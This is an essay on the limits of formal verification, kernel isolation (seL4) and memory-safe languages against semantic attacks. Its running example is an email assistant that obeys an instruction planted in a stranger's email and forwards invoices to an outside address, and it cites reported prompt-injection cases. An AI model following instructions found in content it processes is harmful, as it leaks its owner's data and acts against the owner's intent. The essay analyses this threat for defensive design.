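# Why control of the computing substrate fails to secure against semantic-level exploits

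## Guarantees about mechanism, attacks through meaning

Much of the most rigorous work in computer security concerns the computing substrate, the machinery underneath a program. The substrate consists of the processor, the operating system's kernel (the core program that controls other programs' access to memory, files and the network), the language runtime in which the program executes, and isolation layers such as containers and virtual machines. Engineers can give strong assurances about the substrate, up to a machine-checked proof that a kernel does what its designers specified. Such an assurance is a mechanism-level guarantee, which means it concerns states and operations, such as which program can write to which memory, file or network address.

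An attacker may not need to disturb any of that. If a program acts on what it reads, a well-chosen text can lead it to do harm using only operations it is permitted to perform. This is a semantic-level exploit, an attack that works through what an input means to the program, model or person that interprets it, while every lower layer behaves as specified. Such attacks have become much easier to mount against agents, which are language models that act through connected tools, but the idea and the terms for discussing it are older than agents.

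### What a mechanism can promise

Several of those terms go back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted to share computers among people with different security clearances. The adversary in the study is a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs on the machine. A barrier around the computer doesn't stop someone who is already inside, so Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised accesses. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the privileges (read, write, execute) in the cells.

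Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that every request pass through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, met none of these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse it as a monitor itself, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

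The requirement that no action can avoid the monitor is now called complete mediation. The policy is the set of rules the monitor consults to decide which actions and flows of information are acceptable. The trusted computing base consists of all the parts whose failure would break the security guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, applies these terms to agents. It places the operating system, the sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach), the policy and the reference monitor in the trusted computing base. The language model is outside it and untrusted, so the monitor has to treat the model's requests the way a kernel treats those of a hostile program.

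A specification is the formal statement that a proof shows a system to satisfy. For a tool that sends mail, the specification might be that, given a recipient and a text, it delivers the text to that recipient and nobody else. A policy for the same tool, by contrast, would list the programs that may call it and the recipients they may name. One proof can establish that the tool meets its specification, and another that the monitor enforces the policy. Neither proof shows whether the policy forbids what the owner would want it to forbid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists that question as an open research problem.

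Anderson also had a list of exclusions. He assumed that the reference monitor would have correctly identified users, working hardware, and secure premises and communication lines. User intent is not on the list, and probably did not need to be, because the military classification system already supplied the rules.

### Attacks that break a component and attacks that do not

The classic way to break a component is the buffer overflow. For example, a program might set aside 64 bytes for a user's name and copy in the input without checking its length. A longer input overwrites the adjacent memory, which may include the address from which the processor will fetch its next instructions. An attacker who chooses the bytes carefully can make that address point back into the input, so that the processor runs the attacker's data as code. The processor is still working correctly, since it fetches instructions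 from the address it was given, but the program has violated its specification, which was to store a name.

Mechanism-level defences work well against attacks that inject code into memory. Modern operating systems can mark each region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so a jump into freshly written data fails. Attackers have learned to get around this by stringing together pieces of code that are already in memory. But the protection works without any knowledge of the attacker's goal, because hardware can recognise when the processor is about to execute data.

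In the other kind of attack, every component works as specified. *What Is Information Warfare?*, by Libicki, made this distinction in the mid-1990s, when examples were still mostly imaginary. Hacking makes systems fail, whereas a system under what Libicki called a semantic attack keeps running and appears to work correctly, but gives answers "at variance with reality". For example, a nuclear plant that monitors seismic activity might shut down because someone has made its sensors register an earthquake that never happened.

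In August 2000 the press-release service Internet Wire received a forged email, apparently from the company Emulex, announcing that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. Internet Wire posted the release without checking it, news services passed it on, and Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43 before the hoax came out. The software that carried out preprogrammed sell orders worked correctly, but Schneier (2000) observed in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* that the people who had placed those orders lost the most.

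### The email assistant

The running example is an email assistant built on a language model. Its owner asks it to summarise the day's mail. In one message, a stranger has written an instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address. The assistant forwards them and then delivers a good summary.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes the loop in which a family of popular open-source agents runs. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, starts a list of messages with its standing instructions and the owner's request, then passes the list to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, such as "read the inbox", the runtime executes the call, appends the result to the list and passes the whole list to the model again. If the inbox contains the stranger's sentence, that sentence ends up in the same text as the owner's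 request. All four agents tested in the paper mix trusted and untrusted material in this way.

Suppose the model next outputs a call to the mail tool that would send the invoices to the stranger's address. Each layer represents and handles this call differently.

| Layer | What happens there | What the layer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The assistant's program loads, stores and jumps | The instructions are legal and the memory is of the right kind |
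| Kernel | A process writes bytes to a network connection | This process has permission to use this connection |
| Language runtime | The program hands an address and a message body to a function | Both values are strings, as the function requires |
| Mail tool | A request arrives to send a message with attachments | The address is well formed, the account is logged in, the files exist |

Every check correctly succeeds, because the transfer violates only the owner's intention. The kernel cannot tell the theft from ordinary work by its destination, since all outgoing mail goes first to the owner's own mail server. The tool one layer up does have the recipient's address, and higher layers generally have more information. For example, a kernel can control which files a browser writes, but only the browser can decide which cookies go to which website. Still, none of the four has a record of what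 the owner wanted. The semantic gap is the difference between the terms in which people mean a policy and the terms in which a layer can enforce it.

Adding a reference monitor does not by itself change the outcome. In Anderson's scheme, the monitor limits a program to the permissions an outside authority has granted the program's user. The assistant runs on behalf of the owner, who may send invoices to anyone, so the stranger doesn't need a row in the table, and has none.

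The assistant arguably did break a specification, namely "obey the owner and not the mail", which would put the case with the buffer overflow. But no one has stated that rule formally, so no one can check a language model against it or prove that the model follows it. Developers do write such rules into the standing instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out, however, that the rules then work only through the model, and later text can override them. The border between the two kinds of attack depends partly on what people have managed to specify, so it can move.

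In late 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a case nearly identical to this example as a standing risk. A user asks for draft replies to meeting requests, and white text in a supposed vendor's email instructs the agent to forward confidential mail to an outside address. This is usually called prompt injection, in which a language model reads text as material to process but follows it as an instruction. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reported three flaws of this type, since patched, which researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed on 3 December 2026. The victim did not have to open the message. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants.

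### Three senses of "semantic"

People who argue about semantic attacks often talk past one another, because the word has three meanings in this literature.

In programming theory, a program's semantics is its behaviour, meaning which outputs and effects follow from which inputs. A correctness proof for a kernel is a semantic result in this sense. When the mail tool receives an address and a text and sends the text to that address, it is semantically correct.

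Schneier uses "semantic" to refer to the meaning of a text. His semantic attacks "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content", and he extends the idea to computers that act on false input. In the email example, its meaning makes the stranger's sentence a command, while the rest of the message might be small talk. The model can do damage because it understands the sentence exactly as the stranger meant it.

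The remaining sense is the user's intention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls many security decisions "semantic rather than syntactic" and gives the example of an agent that proposes to delete all .tmp files in a project directory. The command's wording is plain and its behaviour is well defined, but whether it is safe depends on how the user works, and possibly on whether an important file has a name ending in .tmp. The command can do harm even when there is no attacker. Tests of whether agents respect a user's intention have to separate it from permissions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) leaves the unauthorised action technically possible in its tests, because an agent that cannot overstep gives no evidence about whether it would. For some actions, the tests also needed a language model as judge to decide whether the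 agent had overstepped.

A semantic-level exploit works through the meaning of an input, usually a text, and causes harm by defeating someone's intention. A proof about program behaviour is also called "semantic", but it can hold while such an exploit succeeds. People often take false comfort from hearing that a system's semantics have been verified because they confuse the two senses of the word.

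### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

Libicki and Schneier disagreed about the remedy. Libicki expected digital signatures, together with some human oversight, to be ready by the time semantic attacks became practical. Schneier dismissed signatures and authentication as "magic wands" because the attacks target people. The Emulex hoax, Schneier's leading example, doesn't fully support either view. If Internet Wire had demanded a signature, the forgery would have failed, because cryptography can test whether a message comes from Emulex. But a signature would have given no protection against a real Emulex executive with a valid key and a false story.

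The strong thesis, stated so that evidence can bear on it, is that when an attack works through the meaning of an input, no guarantee about mechanism, that is, about states and operations, will prevent the harm. The thesis has to be about harm, since it is hardly worth disputing that a kernel cannot keep a model from being misled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts no security violation if the monitor blocks a forbidden action before it happens, whatever the model was trying to do, and that convention seems right.

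The strong thesis is false if there is one clear case in which the attacker's text fully persuades its reader and a restriction that takes no account of the text still prevents the harm. The email assistant may be such a case. Summarising mail requires reading it but not sending any, so the owner could withhold the mail tool's sending function during that task. Even if the stranger's sentence fully persuaded the model, the model could not send the invoices. A defender of the strong thesis can reply that the stranger will ask for something else, such as leaving the bank's fraud warning out of the summary. Permissions cannot prevent that, because the task requires the model to write the summary. This is a good reply, but it concedes that the restriction protects the invoices.

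On the weak thesis, guarantees about mechanism cover only threats that someone can state in the mechanism's own vocabulary, such as processes, files, addresses and operations, plus labels on data where a system keeps them. "No mail leaves during a summarising task" can be stated in those terms, but "Leave out nothing the owner would want to know" cannot. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of security incidents with AI agents, comes close to this position. It argues that a machine's ability to reach a network address does not show that it is authorised to attack it, and that a limit written in prose constrains no process until somebody translates it into identities, routes, permissions and executable policy. *Agent libOS* (2026), which presents a runtime that controls what agents may do, concedes that hostile text may still induce a harmful action that the policy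 permits.

A guarantee would refute the weak thesis if it reliably told apart two requests that are identical in the mechanism's vocabulary when the owner wants only one of them. Suppose the owner asks the assistant on Monday to forward all invoices to a new bookkeeper at an outside address. On Tuesday, the stranger's message asks for the same with another outside address, which the owner has never mentioned. If the mechanism records only whether an address is inside or outside, the two calls are identical in its vocabulary, and a system that always allowed Monday's and always blocked Tuesday's would be a counterexample. If the mechanism also records where each address came from, its larger vocabulary distinguishes the calls, so telling them apart would not refute the thesis.

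That escape could make the thesis empty, because anyone can wait to see whether the mechanism stopped an attack and then call the attack expressible or inexpressible to match. The test is fair only if the vocabulary is fixed before the attack. The same caution applies to the claim that mechanisms hold within their limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds that every one breached secure information flow, a principle that mechanisms can enforce. This gives some support to the weak thesis and counts against the strong one, but the paper classifies attacks that were already known, which is much easier than writing the policy beforehand.

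Some designers want to extend the mechanism's vocabulary to include intention. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system whose capabilities (unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and authorise its use) would also specify the task and meaning for which an agent may produce an outside effect. A token might cover only "send invoices, for this month's bookkeeping". If that worked in general, the weak thesis would still be true but would matter much less, because mechanisms could express almost everything. But something has to check whether a given email belongs to this month's bookkeeping, and the stranger can look for a harmful message that satisfies a fixed rule or try to write one that persuades a language model.

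## Formally verified kernels

seL4 is a microkernel, which means a kernel cut down to the few services that ordinary programs cannot safely provide for themselves. It manages threads, memory, interrupts and messages between programs, and leaves file systems, device drivers and network software to programs that run on top of it. In 2009 its developers, most of them at the Australian research centre NICTA, proved that its C code does what its specification says. They have since extended the proofs down to the machine code and up to security properties. If a guarantee about mechanism can defeat an attack through meaning anywhere, it should be able to do so here.

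### The chain of proofs

The chain starts from the abstract specification, which describes in formal logic what each system call (a program's request to the kernel) does to the machine's state, but not how the code does it. By 2013 the specification had 4,970 lines and the kernel had 8,830 lines of C.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the code refines the specification. To see what this means, treat both as state machines, C for the code and A for the specification. Let execution(C, s, e) be the set of observable states in which C can end up if it starts in state s and goes through the sequence of events e. Refinement means that for every s and every e:

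execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e)

The kernel's code may implement any option the specification leaves open, but it never does anything the specification does not allow. This rules out buffer overflows and null pointer errors, because the specification contains no such behaviour.

Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025). *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013), which builds on that verification, puts the effort at around 25 person-years.

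A compiler then turns the C code into machine code, and compilers have bugs. For some processor architectures, the developers have used an automatic tool to prove that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does.

The upward part of the chain concerns security. A program on seL4 can access memory or another program only by using a capability, which is an unforgeable token. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell and colleagues (2011) proved that a running program can change only what its capabilities authorise it to change. They also proved that in a suitably configured system no program's authority grows. This took only 10 person-months because they could reason about the short specification and use refinement to extend the results to the code.

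These guarantees hold only if someone initially distributes the capabilities sensibly. The seL4 project therefore offers a language for describing which program gets which capabilities and, on some configurations, a verified program that sets up the machine to match the description. The owner must still decide which capabilities each program should get.

### Noninterference

Integrity limits what a program can change. Confidentiality is harder to define, because a program can infer a secret without reading it, for instance when a request fails only if the secret has a certain value. Noninterference is a definition that covers such inferences. Roughly, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing in the first affects what the second can observe.

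Murray and colleagues proved a version of this for seL4. They divide the system into partitions, each holding some programs and their memory, and a policy lists the permitted flows, written P → Q if information may pass from P to Q. The partitions take turns on a fixed schedule. Write s ~P t if states s and t look the same to partition P, meaning that everything P is entitled to observe is identical in both. Let R be the partition that is currently running. In slightly simplified form, the condition they proved for each step is:

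If s ~P t, and s and t look the same to the scheduler, and (if R → P) s ~R t, then s′ ~P t′

Here s′ and t′ are any states the system can reach in one step from s and t, respectively. A step covers everything a partition does between two clock ticks.

Suppose a machine has two partitions. Partition 2 may read one page of partition 1's memory, and partition 1 may send partition 2 a signal, so the policy contains 1 → 2 but not 2 → 1. Two copies of the machine differ only in a number private to partition 2, which is 7 in one copy and 8 in the other. When partition 2 runs, the condition in parentheses does not apply because 2 → 1 is not in the policy, so the theorem requires partition 1 to look the same in both copies afterwards. Partition 2 therefore cannot pass the number to partition 1, whatever code it runs. In the permitted direction, the theorem compares only copies in which partition 1's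 contents are already the same, so it does not limit what partition 1 can send to partition 2.

The signal was one of the hardest parts to prove. To deliver it, the kernel must read the state of the receiving end, which belongs to partition 2, so the proof had to show that none of this state leaks back to the sender.

Other leaks were real, including one through object deletion. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a program that deletes its own capability can find out whether another partition still holds one. People who had worked on the kernel for years had not thought of this as a channel. Murray and colleagues removed it by requiring every capability that crosses a partition boundary to have a spare copy that no program can reach. They also required all interrupts except the timer's to be disabled, so device drivers must poll their devices.

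More subtly, code can refine its specification and still leak a secret. If the specification requires a call to return "some free number", for example, code that uses a secret to pick the number still meets that requirement. The team spent about 23 of the project's 51 person-months making the specification more definite so that no such choice remained visible to programs. The project produced 27,756 lines of proof about information flow.

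The result is relevant to language models because of its threat model. Murray and colleagues assume that, once the system has started, all code outside the kernel is malicious and the malicious programs cooperate. The attacker knows the kernel's code and the system's configuration, and may try any sequence of instructions and system calls. These assumptions already cover an assistant that steals invoices after following instructions in a stranger's email, so the theorem holds regardless of how the assistant was compromised.

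### What the proofs assume

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. Several concern code or hardware that others have now verified, though for a different kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved properties of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, directly on a detailed model of a computer based on RISC-V, an open processor design.

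| What the seL4 proofs assume | Why it matters | How verification can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct | They handle entry to and exit from the kernel | The xv6 proof covers all of that kernel's assembly |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code are correct | Every theorem starts from the state they create | The seL4 team verified an earlier version at the design level; the xv6 proof covers booting |
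| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | A stale entry could expose the wrong memory | The xv6 proof models the translation hardware |
| Devices with direct memory access (DMA) are absent or behave well | Such a device can overwrite the kernel without asking the processor | Developers can verify the drivers; the xv6 model includes a disk controller with DMA |
| No secrets leak through timing (confidentiality only) | Programs can measure how long their own operations take | Time protection, described below |
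| The hardware works as its formal model predicts | Everything else rests on it | Better models help, but some physical assumption always remains |

Real defects have turned up in these gaps. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code that the kernel relies on. The xv6 work also uncovered a bug in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor, which the proof was meant to assume correct. The xv6 proof does not yet include noninterference, so it does not fully supersede seL4's.

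Timing is the most awkward entry in the table. Suppose two programs, S and T, take turns on one processor. S fills the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Then T runs, and the data it reads replaces some of S's data in the cache. When S runs again, it can time its own reads, and the slow ones show which part of memory T used. Both programs read only what they are allowed to read, so every check on memory access succeeds.

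Time protection is the planned remedy. The kernel divides the large shared cache between the partitions. At each switch, it also wipes the small caches inside the processor core and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals no information. Researchers have implemented this for seL4 on Arm and x86 processors, and on RISC-V with some hardware support. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress and the extension to the C code was unfinished.

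Permitted communication makes timing leaks worse. If S may send data to T through a shared page, T disturbs the cache by reading it, and S can measure the disturbance. A channel that is one-way in memory therefore also lets information flow back from T to S through timing. Sison reports that software fixes were slow, wasted memory or still leaked, and that the group has moved to a processor cache with dedicated support for wiping one partition's share.

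Sison also describes a gap at the interface between the kernel and the programs running on it. Verifying a program that runs on seL4 requires knowing exactly what each system call guarantees to its caller. The existing theorems do not provide this in a usable form, but this gap, too, can be closed by proving more theorems.

### What was stated and what was meant

Murray and colleagues note that attackers have broken many published security proofs, and give three explanations: the logic was wrong, the assumptions were unrealistic, or the property was too weak or did not mean what people thought. Machine checking practically eliminates faulty logic, and the work on booting, DMA and timing reduces the assumptions. More proof of this kind does not fix a property that fails to capture what people want. The seL4 project warns that its proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily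 what you mean". Its developers therefore keep testing verified code, and some of the tests check whether the kernel's interface is what they intended rather than what they specified.

The xv6 theorem states that if a user types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world", apart from a few listed errors. But if the user types "echo xx > /sh", which replaces the shell, the program that reads commands, with two letters of junk, the theorem allows any output, even after a restart. The kernel is still intact and has carried out the command correctly. The theorem cannot take into account whether the user meant to wreck the machine or copied the line from a malicious web page.

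A proof can expose a bad specification when somebody can state formally what the specification was for. The deletion channel in seL4 was part of the specification, and the C code implemented it correctly. Murray and colleagues found the channel when they stated confidentiality as a separate formal property and discovered that the specification did not satisfy it. Such a proof still leaves open whether the flow policy itself is right.

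### The assistant on a verified kernel

Suppose the owner of the email assistant runs it on seL4. One partition contains the mail program, which holds the mailbox and the network connection. Another contains the assistant and its language model. The owner doesn't need to rewrite the assistant, because a partition can hold an entire Linux system. The owner sometimes wants the assistant to send mail, so the policy permits information to flow in both directions between the two partitions.

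The assistant reads the stranger's message along with the rest, and the model's output directs it to forward the invoices. The assistant writes them, with the stranger's address, into the memory page reserved for outgoing mail. Functional correctness holds because each system call does what the specification says. Integrity holds because the assistant has a capability to write to that page. Noninterference also holds. Because the policy includes assistant → mail, the property compares only states in which the assistant's contents are the same, so it doesn't restrict what the assistant sends to mail. The invoices are therefore sent even though every theorem holds and every assumption is true.

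NICTA's slides *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification* (2013) illustrate information flow with partitions called Internet, Malware Filter, Audit and Work. Such a policy can allow traffic from the Internet to the filter and from the filter to the work machine, but no direct flow. seL4 can then guarantee that nothing bypasses the filter, but not that the filter recognises malware. Nor could it guarantee that another filter would recognise unwanted invoices.

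Suppose the owner wants only summaries. The mail program places messages on a page that the assistant can read but not write. The assistant writes its summary to another page, which a display program can read. Neither the assistant nor the display program has any capability that leads back to the mail program or to the network.

Suppose two copies of this machine differ only inside the assistant's partition. In one copy the stranger's text fully controls the model's output, and in the other it has no effect. Noninterference requires the mail program's partition to look the same in both copies after the assistant runs. The assistant therefore cannot make the mail program send the invoices, or even a single word from them, whatever the stranger's text says. This is the previous section's counterexample to the strong thesis, now backed by a machine-checked theorem.

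The protection has limits, most of which follow from the policy:

- The mail program still holds both the invoices and the network connection. It does not treat sentences in an email as orders, but a memory error in the code that parses messages could still hand it to an attacker, so it would be a good candidate for verification.
- If the display program loads pictures from web addresses in the summary, the assistant has a path to the outside through the display, and the owner has permitted it without noticing.
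- Timing remains open. A hostile assistant could in principle signal through the shared cache, though it would need an accomplice in another partition to measure the delays.
- The assistant can't look anything up or call a language model on a provider's server. Giving it a connection for that purpose puts a route to the outside back into the policy.

The summary may also be false, and no arrangement of partitions will help with that. So the weak thesis fits seL4 well. The kernel can enforce a rule about flows between partitions whatever text they process, but its theorems don't cover which invoices the owner wants to send.

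### Cheaper proofs

Few projects can spend 20 person-years verifying fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and for a long time this was the obvious objection to formal verification. AI has reduced the labor required. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in 102 days, including the time to build the framework. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 1.6 million lines of proof, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The two researchers planned the work and were heavily involved in designing the specifications, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper.

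Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came largely from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, programs that run a library on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a claim about all inputs and then proved it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

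The Russian-language news site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers.

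"Does not crash" is an unusually convenient specification because it is nearly the same for every program and hardly anyone disputes it. But it covers very little of what a program should do. If an attacker tricks a mail tool into sending out invoices, a tool that never crashes will send them more reliably.

Kleppmann had predicted much of this in December 2025, arguing that verification will become mainstream as AI makes proofs easier to produce. The difficulty will then be making sure that the specification captures the properties people care about. Kleppmann was not very worried about this, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and AI could help translate between formal and ordinary language at what seemed a manageable risk.

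The prediction about cost has held up. Looking back after a year in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) finds it hard to deny that verification has gone mainstream, but adds that verified systems can still have bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, say the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. The cryptography company Succinct found the same when it formalised a protocol with Claude. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, published by Succinct, reports that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review, and that a full protocol can require checking a thousand lines by hand. The total human time was still only one to two times what it took to write the paper, whereas ten times is common.

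Kleppmann's reassurance is weaker than the prediction. seL4's specification is indeed tiny next to its proof, at some 5,000 lines against 200,000, but a proof checker catches only mistakes in the proof. It rejects a bad proof, so an AI can keep trying until it has a good one. If the statement being proved is wrong, the checker will still accept a correct proof of it, and someone has to notice the error.

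A post on kirancodes.me shows how easy it is to miss what a proof does not cover. Its example is a compression program that the developers had verified with the proof assistant Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The author had a Claude agent attack the program, and in 105 million test runs the agent found no memory error in the verified code. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), it did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. The theorem is sensible, but a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it, since the theorem does not require the output to be smaller.

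For a compressor, someone will spot the omission and add a line. Kleppmann's argument works well for software like this, whose purpose people can write down once they think about it, and much of the machinery around an AI agent is similar. Verifying the mail program in the summarising design, for example, would until recently have cost more than most owners could justify, and now it might take weeks. A verified mail program could also enforce rules that a kernel cannot express, such as "send only to people in the address book", which would stop the stranger unless the stranger is in it. Cheaper proofs can therefore widen the range of rules that come with a guarantee. But the rule the owner has in mind, to send what they would want sent, still lacks a formal statement, and even an AI that can prove almost anything about a program needs a formal statement to prove.

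## Memory-safe languages and injection attacks

The mail program in the summarising design on seL4 still needed protection from memory errors in its message parser. Verification would provide it, but writing the program in a language that prevents such errors takes less work and is much more common.

### What a checked language guarantees

Spatial memory safety means that every access through a pointer falls inside the object the pointer was made for. A buffer overflow violates this. Temporal memory safety means that the object still exists when the access happens. A use-after-free violates this, because the program releases a block of memory, keeps a pointer to it, and uses the pointer after the block has been reused. According to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), which evaluates processors with built-in memory protection, a spatial error can overwrite a variable on which security depends,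 and a temporal error can give an attacker control of freed memory that holds pointers to code.

C and C++ leave both rules to the programmer. Java, Python and Go check array indices at run time, forbid arithmetic on raw addresses, and rely on a garbage collector, which frees an object only when the program can no longer reach it. Rust has no garbage collector. Each value has one owner and disappears with it, and at any moment a program may hold either several read-only references to a value or a single reference that can change it. The compiler therefore rejects this fragment:

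```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{first}");
```

Adding a fourth element may move the list to a larger block and free the old one, which would leave `first` pointing at freed memory. The equivalent C++ compiles without a warning.

The formal version of the guarantee is a type-soundness theorem. Write ⊢ e : T if the type checker accepts program e with type T, and e → e′ if e becomes e′ in one step of execution. The theorem usually combines two results:

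- **Progress:** if ⊢ e : T, then e has finished, has stopped with an error the language defines, or can take another step.
- **Preservation:** if ⊢ e : T and e → e′, then ⊢ e′ : T.

It follows by induction that an accepted program never reaches a state for which the language has no rule, such as reading a freed object. Java and Rust do have a rule for an index beyond the end of an array, which is to raise an error. The theorem therefore allows a program to crash, but not to continue with corrupted memory. This holds for every input, but a well-typed program can still mail every invoice to anyone who asks.

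In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), Rust's features eliminated or mitigated 18 known vulnerabilities in interpreters translated from C. Two others remained, and both let an attacker crash the program by making it recurse until it ran out of stack space.

Real languages also have a trusted computing base. Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe`, which permits a few operations that the compiler cannot check. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, notes that memory errors in Rust nearly always require this keyword. But Rust's standard library contains a lot of unsafe code beneath its safe interfaces, so programmers who never use the keyword still depend on unsafe code. Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory errors in the library with an AI scanner, and Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard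 Library*, reports that entirely safe code could trigger some of them.

### What happened on Android

Microsoft estimated in 2019 that memory errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in its products over the preceding decade. The best evidence on the effect of changing languages in a large project comes from Android, whose developers began moving new code to memory-safe languages around 2019. Google (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports a share below 20% for 2025.

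The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share therefore didn't fall only because other kinds of bugs became more common.

Surprisingly, Google achieved this while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Its explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the old ones. If a vulnerability survives for λ years on average, the density in code of age t is roughly

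density(t) = density(0) × e^(−t/λ)

With λ = 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A broader study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce the factor to 3.4. With either factor, a project that stops adding unsafe code gets safer even if it doesn't rewrite its existing code. Google also made its existing C and C++ safer over the same years, so the change of language probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

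Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust on Android, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one bug, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines, and people have had many more years to search the C and C++ code. The true ratio could be far from 5,000, but Rust would still have far fewer of these vulnerabilities. About 4% of the Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, so even the code exempt from some of Rust's safety checks seems to have done little damage.

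### The classes that remain

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities now have causes other than memory-safety errors. For software in general, the best overview is MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the latest edition of an annual list that ranks types of flaws by frequency and severity. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, based the list on 39,080 vulnerability records. The list also shows how many flaws of each type appear in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The table sorts the 25 entries by what goes wrong.

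| Kind of flaw | Places in the Top 25 | Known exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 5, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14, 16 | 39 |
| Injection: the program treats input as code or commands | 1, 2, 9, 10, 23 | 40 |
| Missing or faulty checks on who may do what | 4, 17, 19, 21, 24 | 16 |
| Others, such as unsafe file paths and uploads | 3, 6, 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25 | 28 |

Memory errors remain common, but most of this list would remain without them. Cross-site scripting, in which a website delivers an attacker's text to other visitors as part of a page's code, ranks first, and SQL injection ranks second. A memory-safe language doesn't prevent either of these, and it doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting to restrict the administrators' page to administrators, which Kobzol gives as an example of a mistake possible in any language.

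The list cannot show whether memory errors are becoming rarer, because the counting method changed, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Three of the seven memory entries are new only because earlier editions merged them into broader ones. The order also depends on which flaws are counted. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks only exploited flaws and puts operating-system command injection first, followed by two memory errors, with SQL injection outside the top ten.

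### Memory-safe programs that interpret text

Injection flaws arise in programs that interpret text, and interpreters pose a problem for memory safety too. *A Star is Reborn* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the interpreter for PHP, the language behind more than 60% of websites. The interpreter is written in C, and in the version studied, a crafted cookie can make it free a value that the script still uses.

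Suppose a developer translates the interpreter into safe Rust in the obvious way, keeping PHP's values in numbered slots and reusing the most recently freed slot first. The crafted cookie still makes the interpreter free a value too early, so the script's record now contains the number of an empty slot. The script then loads its database password, and the interpreter stores it in that slot. When the web page tries to display the user's name from the record, it displays the password instead. The slot number is in range and the slot holds a valid value, so the interpreter has broken none of Rust's rules.

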